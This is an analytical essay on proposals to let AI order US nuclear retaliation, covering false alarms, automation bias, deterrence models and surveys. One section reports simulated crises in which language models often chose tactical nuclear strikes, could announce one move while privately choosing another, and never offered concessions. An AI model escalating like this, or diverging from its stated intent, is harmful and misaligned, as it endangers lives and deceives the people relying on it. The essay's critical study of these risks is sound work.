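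An enemy could also destroy the sensors. If the machine treats the loss of several satellites as evidence of an attack, a technical failure or a conventional strike in space could bring it closer to launching, but if it ignores the loss, an enemy can blind it before attacking. A president faces the same ambiguity but can telephone the other government or wait.

People can be deceived too. Hart and Goldwater noted some confusion at the command posts in June 1980 even after officers had decided that the data were false. They asked, without claiming to know, whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of false data.

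### Would people do better?

Lowther complained that critics expected perfection from AI but not from people, and he is right that stress, groupthink and bias cause people to make mistakes. In an account reprinted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, a former secretary of defense, described a night when Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The Archive links these calls to the November 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980. The figure of 2,200 would fit a fault that turned zeros into twos.

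The absence of mistaken launches also does not prove that people are highly reliable. American warning radars have produced false alarms since at least 1960, when one in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, so the record covers about 66 years. If people launched by mistake once every 22 years on average, they would still have a 5 percent chance of going 66 years without a mistaken launch. The record alone therefore cannot show that people do better than a machine that errs once in 50 years.

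Lowther's other point, that layers of protection would guard against an AI's errors as they have against human ones, gives his proposal less support. In all three alarms, one of the layers that worked was people who could doubt the computers, and an automatic launch would remove them from the last step. Designers could require several AI models to agree before a launch, but models trained on similar simulations would tend to make similar mistakes. Lowther does not explain which layers would replace the officers and the president.

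Even if people remain in place, automation bias may keep them from doubting the machine. Field describes a study of pilots who told researchers they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterward told the researchers there had been other evidence when there had been none. In Horowitz's words, the risk is that a future Petrov "doesn't use his judgment, or that there is no Petrov."

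In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson finds no sign that putting a human in the loop prevents automation bias. People who share a task with a machine tend to make less effort, much as they do when they share it with other people. Johnson cites Army investigators who found that automation bias contributed to Patriot missile crews firing on friendly aircraft in 2003. Training can help. In one study, people who had learned about the bias made fewer errors of certain kinds.

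Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, is mainly an argument against AI that advises people, since a fully automatic system has nobody in the chain. It even slightly supports the proposal, because a president who merely confirms the machine's warning adds little protection. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. She also describes a case where the machine is more trustworthy than the person. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely.

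In September 2024, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, made a broader case for machine judgment in three essays for the college's online journal, *War Room*. The last is dated September 19 (Gerras and Hill 2024). The first, *Meat Versus Machines*, argues that human intuition has no inherent advantage over AI. It cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that even crude statistical methods matched or beat clinicians' predictions. It also cites Daniel Kahneman's view that expert intuition is reliable only with a predictable environment, repeated practice, and quick, clear feedback, all of which are rare in war.

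Kahneman's conditions also explain why Kahn's carrier example does not apply to nuclear warning. Carriers launch aircraft constantly, and engineers learn at once if something goes wrong. Nobody has that experience with nuclear attacks. Meehl's statistical methods also needed past cases with known outcomes. Hill and Gerras argue that an AI can survive its mistakes and learn from them more easily than a soldier can, but after a mistaken nuclear launch there might be nobody left to correct it. The essay gives good reason to doubt that officers are experts at recognizing a nuclear attack, but it does not show that a machine would be an expert.

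In the second essay, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that people will be too slow for AI-driven warfare and will cope by approving decisions in bulk or deferring to the machine. They quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes bombing targets, who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he added nothing but "a stamp of approval." Their argument concerns conventional war, in which many decisions must be made quickly. Singer points out that nuclear forces aim mostly at large targets chosen beforehand and do not fight in such rapid cycles.

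Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI adviser. That is possible, but an AI that gave great weight to human life might decline to retaliate at all, and Lowther and McGiffin want a system that an enemy can count on to retaliate.

### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the newest evidence concerns large language models, the general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots, rather than the narrow kind of system Lowther and McGiffin preferred. It is more relevant to AI advisers than to their proposal, but it shows how steady the judgment of modern AI is.

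Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and a random accident occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident was told that the move was accidental.

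Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice by escalating severe nuclear moves that GPT-5.2 had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This matters for a system meant to act when time is short. However, Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

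The models' predictions are more relevant to recognizing an attack. The models usually forecast their opponents' moves fairly well, but some of their worst errors came just before a nuclear strike. In one game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to stay below the nuclear threshold because GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. An officer who has lived through many false alarms could likewise dismiss a real one.

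Singer objects that such studies assume a leader who has handed the decision to a machine or follows its advice, which he considers politically implausible. He also repeats the claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time, but Payne gives that figure as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and demonstrations. The rates for each model are a better guide to actual nuclear use. The evidence is also limited because the models played only 21 games, which one side could win and which involved no real casualties. They might behave differently if a government asked them to assess a real warning.

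*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design with far more data. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, added sentences that increased the pressure. They asked each of eight models the resulting 9,514 questions five times, with the possible answers in random order.

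All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Nuclear use stayed below 2 percent for every model. Nuclear threats and use together made up 31 percent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

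The inconsistency is troubling, but part of it comes from running the models with a setting that allows random variation between answers. Engineers could turn this down and get steadier answers, though not necessarily better ones. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with five matching answers on 72 percent of questions, and it also chose nuclear use most often. The study has no correct answers or human experts for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would be steadier. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are no longer the strongest models. Most importantly, the models received descriptions of what was happening and had to choose a response. Neither study tested whether a model could tell from raw sensor data if an attack was real.

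### What better AI would and would not fix

Several objections from 2019 and 2020 are less convincing now. CSIS pointed to self-driving cars confused by jaywalkers and bad weather, and to faulty facial recognition, but those were weaknesses of particular systems. Klare wrote that machines cannot assess intent or context and are incapable of Petrov's doubts. But a program can report low confidence, and language models now take political context into account. When Jensen and colleagues examined a sample of answers in detail, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Mentioning such facts does not show that the models weigh them reliably.

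Other objections would remain however capable the AI became. Better software could lower the rate of false alarms, perhaps by a lot, but it would not supply examples of real nuclear attacks. Enemies would have better AI too, and could use it to find ways to deceive the machine. Better software also would not settle who should be held responsible for a mistaken launch.

Some failures would also begin outside the AI. The GAO (1985), Congress's auditing office, traced the earlier false warnings to a bad chip and lax test procedures rather than errors of judgment. Johnson notes that people trust machines more as the machines become more reliable, so automation bias may get worse as AI improves.

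### A test that could justify trust

The obvious test is to run the machine beside the human warning system, with live data but no connection to any weapon, and record every time it would have launched. Testers could replay the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. They could insert simulated attacks at different points in the network without telling the operators, switch off sensors, and simulate small, realistic attacks that Petrov's rule would dismiss. They could also use a method from Jensen and colleagues: give the machine identical data many times and change details that should not matter.

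A machine that failed a trial would clearly be unfit to order a launch, but one that passed could still be unfit. Thirty years without a mistaken launch order would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that such mistakes happen less than once every ten years on average. Showing that they happen less than once every 5,000 years would take about 15,000 years without one. Simulations could supply more cases, but testers would first have to show that simulated attacks resemble real ones, and they have no real ones for comparison. A long trial could justify using the machine to give officers a second opinion, particularly if it often caught false alarms that they had missed.

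Engineers could test a machine more convincingly if it waited for explosions before acting. Past nuclear tests left seismic, light and radiation records that it should recognize, and earthquakes, lightning and mining blasts regularly provide signals that it should reject. It would be harder to test whether the machine could tell if the country's leaders were dead or only cut off by a broken radio link.

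## Would an automatic threat deter better?

An attacker might hope to escape retaliation by killing America's leaders. A dead hand, a machine that would retaliate anyway, would remove that hope and the reason to attack. This argument depends on what an adversary believes beforehand, so it applies even if the machine never launches anything. Lowther and McGiffin think shrinking warning time is changing how adversaries weigh risk against reward. In his reply, Lowther wanted adversaries never to doubt, "even for a moment," that the United States could command its nuclear forces.

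An adversary might doubt America's ability to retaliate, because it expects the leaders to be dead and the communication links cut. Or it might doubt America's willingness, because it expects surviving leaders to hold back when retaliation would save nobody and could bring a further attack. Lowther and McGiffin worry about ability, but the best-known argument for automatic threats is about willingness.

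### Schelling's black box

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a known probability of setting off a total war. Its owner tells the Russians that the box will keep running until they meet his demands, and shows them that he cannot stop it. Since he no longer decides whether war happens, they gain nothing by testing his nerve. Schelling adds in a footnote that making the box more automatic may make the tactic less risky, because the enemy has less reason to hold out and prolong the danger.

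Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, applies this reasoning to a machine that launches in response to an adversary's actions. The machine would carry out a threat even when a president might lose the resolve to do so, so the adversary could not hope for a change of heart. The argument holds only if the machine's owner has clearly told the adversary what it will do. An adversary that has never heard of the machine, or thinks it is a bluff, will not be deterred by it.

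However, Schelling designed his box to force an adversary to do something, and it creates danger from the first day. A dead hand does nothing before an attack unless it malfunctions. Schelling distinguishes the two cases, writing that in ordinary deterrence, threatening too much "may be superfluous but not self-defeating."

He was also addressing a different problem from Lowther and McGiffin's. Arms Control Wonk (2017) traces his idea to the defense of West Berlin, which NATO could not hold with conventional forces. Moscow could reasonably doubt that an American president would risk national suicide for part of a foreign city, but it would have much less reason to doubt retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. Johnson cites research on the psychology of revenge, which helps explain why leaders readily commit to retaliation with no strategic benefit. The case for an American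 dead hand therefore depends mostly on whether an attacker thinks the United States would be able to retaliate.

### How much certainty an attacker needs

As a rough model, suppose an attacker gains G if the United States does not retaliate, loses L if it does, and gets zero by not attacking. If the attacker thinks the probability of retaliation is r, the expected result of attacking is (1 − r)G − rL, which is negative when r is greater than G/(G + L). Schelling derives the same threshold, with the gain set at 1.

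If the attacker would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as it could gain from the attack, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent. The table shows the expected result of an attack, in multiples of G.

| Attacker's estimate of r | Expected result of attacking | Does the attacker attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | Yes |
| 0.5% | +0.5 | Yes |
| 2% | −1 | No |
| 90% | −90 | No |
| 99% | −99 | No |

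Raising r, the probability of retaliation, from almost zero to 2 percent prevents an attack, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent only makes attacking, already a terrible choice, slightly worse for an attacker who was already deterred.

For automation to make a difference in this model, Russian or Chinese leaders must now believe they have at least a 99 percent chance of escaping retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin offer no evidence that these leaders believe this. The proposal's critics need only show that the leaders put the chance of retaliation above 1 percent. When O'Brien objected in War on the Rocks that the proposal rests on an unrealistic view of the nuclear threat, he was in effect claiming that the leaders already consider retaliation likely enough to deter them.

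The submarines make that claim plausible. Even if an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine, as discussed earlier, at least one of eight would survive about a third of the time. Suppose the attacker also thought an order had only a one in ten chance of reaching the survivors. Then r would still be about 3.4 percent, three times the threshold.

These results depend on the ratio of L to G, and nobody knows what ratio a foreign leader has in mind. If L were only ten times G, the threshold would be about 9 percent, and if the two were equal, it would be 50 percent. A dictator who expected to lose power and be killed anyway might not think he had much more to lose.

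The model fits Horowitz's view that a country unsure it could launch a second strike has more reason to automate. Johnson suggests North Korea, or perhaps China, as examples.

### When war already seems likely

The model is least reliable in a crisis, because it assumes that Russia loses nothing by not attacking. Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the United States is about to strike, and that such a strike would hurt Russia as much as American retaliation would. Waiting then has an expected loss of 50G. The threshold rises to 51/101, or about 50 percent, so a machine that raised Moscow's estimate of r from 40 to 60 percent would prevent an attack.

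This is a better argument for the proposal than any Lowther and McGiffin make about deterrence in calmer times. But a machine that launches on warning could make Moscow more afraid of waiting. If fear of a false alarm raised Moscow's estimate of the chance of an American strike from 50 to 70 percent, the threshold would rise to about 70 percent, and raising r to 60 percent would no longer be enough.

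Schelling described the opposite effect in his later book *Arms and Influence*, in a passage reprinted by the blog Isegoria. He argued that a force that can survive without acting on warning gives "double security," because its owner can take time to check an ambiguous alarm and an enemy that knows this can wait too. But he also thought deterrence may be weaker in a crisis if the enemy knows that a country distrusts its warning system and will wait for the bombs to land. This drawback is large for a country whose weapons would not survive the wait, but small for one with submarines at sea.

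The model also leaves out smaller attacks. An adversary might jam satellites, hack a command network or explode one warhead far from any city, hoping to stay below whatever level would trigger the machine. Leaders also may not calculate as the model assumes. Johnson writes that they tend to overestimate their control over events and to see an adversary as more centralized and disciplined than it is. Fear can make them more cautious, while anger can make them misjudge the risks. A threat of retaliation also cannot deter an accidental launch, whether the response is automatic or ordered by a person.

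### Making the other side believe it

A secret system would not deter anyone, so the United States would have to announce it, which would openly break its public commitments to human control. The Soviet system Perimeter also had to be known to deter anyone, but Blair did not describe it publicly until eight years after it went on duty. Until then, it could reassure Soviet leaders but could deter Washington only to the extent that Washington knew about it.

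Announcing the machine would not prove that it was real. In his earlier article, Johnson uses the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's comparison of brinkmanship to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A country that automates its response but cannot demonstrate this before a crisis is like a driver who has removed the wheel but cannot show the other driver that he can no longer swerve.

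In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz explain why a government would struggle to prove that it had automated its retaliation. No government would hand over the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Governments would also be tempted to claim to have a machine they had not built, and adversaries would know this. Public statements could help by putting a leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages might confirm them. A successful test would show that the machine could launch a missile, but not that it stayed switched on after the test.

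Schwartz and Horowitz point out that an adversary need not be certain that the machine works to be deterred by it. In the threshold model, this holds when r is close to zero. If L were 100 times G, an attacker who thought there was a 5 percent chance of a working machine would be deterred. But a good bluff could have the same effect without the danger of a real machine, as could the existing doubt about whether an officer aboard an airborne command post may order retaliation.

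### What the extra certainty costs

Schelling also considered threats that might be carried out by mistake, and compared them to a watchdog. A dog that is more likely to bite trespassers may also be more likely to bite people who are just walking past. In his model, the side making the threat gains 1 if its adversary complies and loses Y if it carries out the threat. Let π be the probability that it carries out the threat after being defied, and aπ the probability that it does so by mistake when the adversary has complied. The threat is worth making only if

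(1 − aπ) − aπY > 0, which means that π < 1/[a(1 + Y)].

Suppose Y is 100 and a is 2 percent. A threat is then worth making only if π is below about 50 percent, so threatening certain retaliation would be worse than making no threat. A threat with a π of 2 percent would deter an adversary for whom L is 100 times G, and its chance of being carried out by mistake would be only 0.04 percent. Schelling concludes that the best threat barely exceeds the threshold.

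Nobody would build a deterrent that worked only one time in fifty, because nobody can measure an adversary's threshold that precisely. Schelling's result also assumes that the risk of a mistake grows in proportion to the certainty of the threat, though good engineering might prevent this. Still, the result reveals a problem with Lowther's goal of removing every doubt, because certainty beyond the threshold prevents no more attacks and so is not worth even a small extra risk of a mistake.

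The false-alarm rates here are the illustrative ones used earlier. Assume that without the machine a nuclear attack would come once in 1,000 years, and that a mistaken launch would be about as disastrous as an attack, because the other country would retaliate. A machine that launched on warning and made one mistake in 50 years would cause 20 disasters in 1,000 years and prevent at most one. A machine that waited for explosions and made one mistake in 50,000 years would be worth having if it deterred more than one attack in 50. If a common fault raised its error rate to one in 500 years, it would cause two disasters for each one it could prevent.

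Herman Kahn's criteria for a good deterrent raise a similar worry. According to the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. Automation makes retaliation more inexorable by removing the person who could stop a mistaken launch, but this also makes the deterrent less controllable and probably more prone to accidents.

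Johnson also argues that a machine acting without human intervention is not a proper authority, and under just war theory only a proper authority may take a country to war. Better engineering would not answer this objection, and the president's advance approval answers it no better than it answered O'Brien's argument about accountability.

### Three surveys about Estonia

No government is known to have threatened another with an automatic launch system in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked British citizens and members of parliament to imagine such a threat. They registered their hypotheses before running the surveys.

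In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia under Vladimir Putin has invaded Estonia, which Britain is bound to defend as a fellow NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the automated version, Russian AI would launch as soon as early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system is switched on.

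Participants estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They also rated their support for crossing it and estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross it. The first survey, in September 2023, gave each of 800 citizens one of the two versions. The second, in February 2024, repeated this with about 1,060 citizens. It left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because these might have exaggerated the contrast between the versions. The third, in October 2024, gave 117 members of parliament both versions in random order.

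| Survey | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO acts | Support for crossing Putin's line | Expected chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 citizens | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 members of parliament | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

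In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that the public's average estimate of the chance of nuclear use increased by over 13 points. Their sample of more than 1,000 people matches the size of the second survey. In both surveys, the increase is in this average, not in the share of people who expected an attack.

In the first survey, 20 percent of citizens also strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin controlled it. But between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it, depending on the version. Many people were evidently willing to run a much higher risk than the 1 percent in the threshold model. They may have thought an alliance promise was worth that risk, or taken a hypothetical nuclear war less seriously than a real one.

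The parliamentarians' answers are harder to explain, because they were more willing to give in to the automated threat even though they did not find it noticeably more believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, puts their average estimate of the likelihood of Russian nuclear use at 39.1 percent with automation and 38.5 percent without. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or members may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The survey did not test either explanation.

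A nine-point difference among 117 members is about ten or eleven people, so the result needs repeating with a larger group. The members also saw both versions, so they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies that found this seldom changes the results.

In the earlier paper, making the nuclear threat explicit had about twice as much effect on parliamentarians as automating it. Before reading the nuclear threats, participants read a version in which Putin only vaguely warned NATO not to attack. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised the parliamentarians' willingness to back down by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added another 0.18 points.

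### From a Russian threat to American retaliation

These results are good evidence that automation can sometimes make a threat more effective, but they apply only partly to an American dead hand. In the Estonia scenario, Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons first, to keep territory he has just seized, even though NATO could retaliate. People have good reason to doubt that he would do it, so a machine that would launch regardless of the consequences could make the threat much more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that nuclear weapons already seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's own territory. An American promise to retaliate for such an attack is much easier to believe than Putin's threat, so automation would add less to it.

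The surveys also left out the situation a dead hand is designed for, in which the country's leader has been killed. Putin is alive and in command in both versions, and respondents weren't asked whether Russia could still retaliate without him. To test something closer to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, researchers could describe a surprise attack on Washington to military planners, vary how many submarines and command links were likely to survive, and ask the planners to estimate the chance of retaliation with and without an automated system. If the threshold model is right, automation would change their decisions only in the versions where almost nothing survived.

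The scenario told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine was real. A Russian or Chinese leader would have to judge an American claim on much less evidence. British citizens and legislators deciding whether to defend an ally may also think quite differently from a leader considering a first strike.

The fear of accidents probably applies more directly to an American system, at least among the public, but it would affect the two countries differently. In this scenario, NATO's fear of a mistaken launch helps Putin by giving NATO another reason to stay out of Estonia. The United States wants its adversaries to feel safe as long as they do not attack. If they feared a mistaken American launch even while holding back, restraint would seem less safe.

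Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automatic launch even though their surveys found some benefit in it. They call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest," and note that large shares of both the public and parliament did not change their views. They weigh this effect against the dangers of malfunction and hacking, citing the automated flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Like Klare, they also worry about the speed of computers, and cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, from which markets recovered, whereas a nuclear strike could not be undone.

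They expect that a government losing a conventional war, or afraid of a decapitation strike, might still be tempted to automate nuclear launch. They mainly advise nuclear-armed states to strengthen their second-strike forces, so that an automated threat gives an adversary less leverage. They also recommend threatening sanctions against any country caught building such a system, and a binding agreement among the nuclear powers not to automate launch. They concede that verifying the agreement might be impossible, but think breaking a formal promise would at least be more politically damaging.
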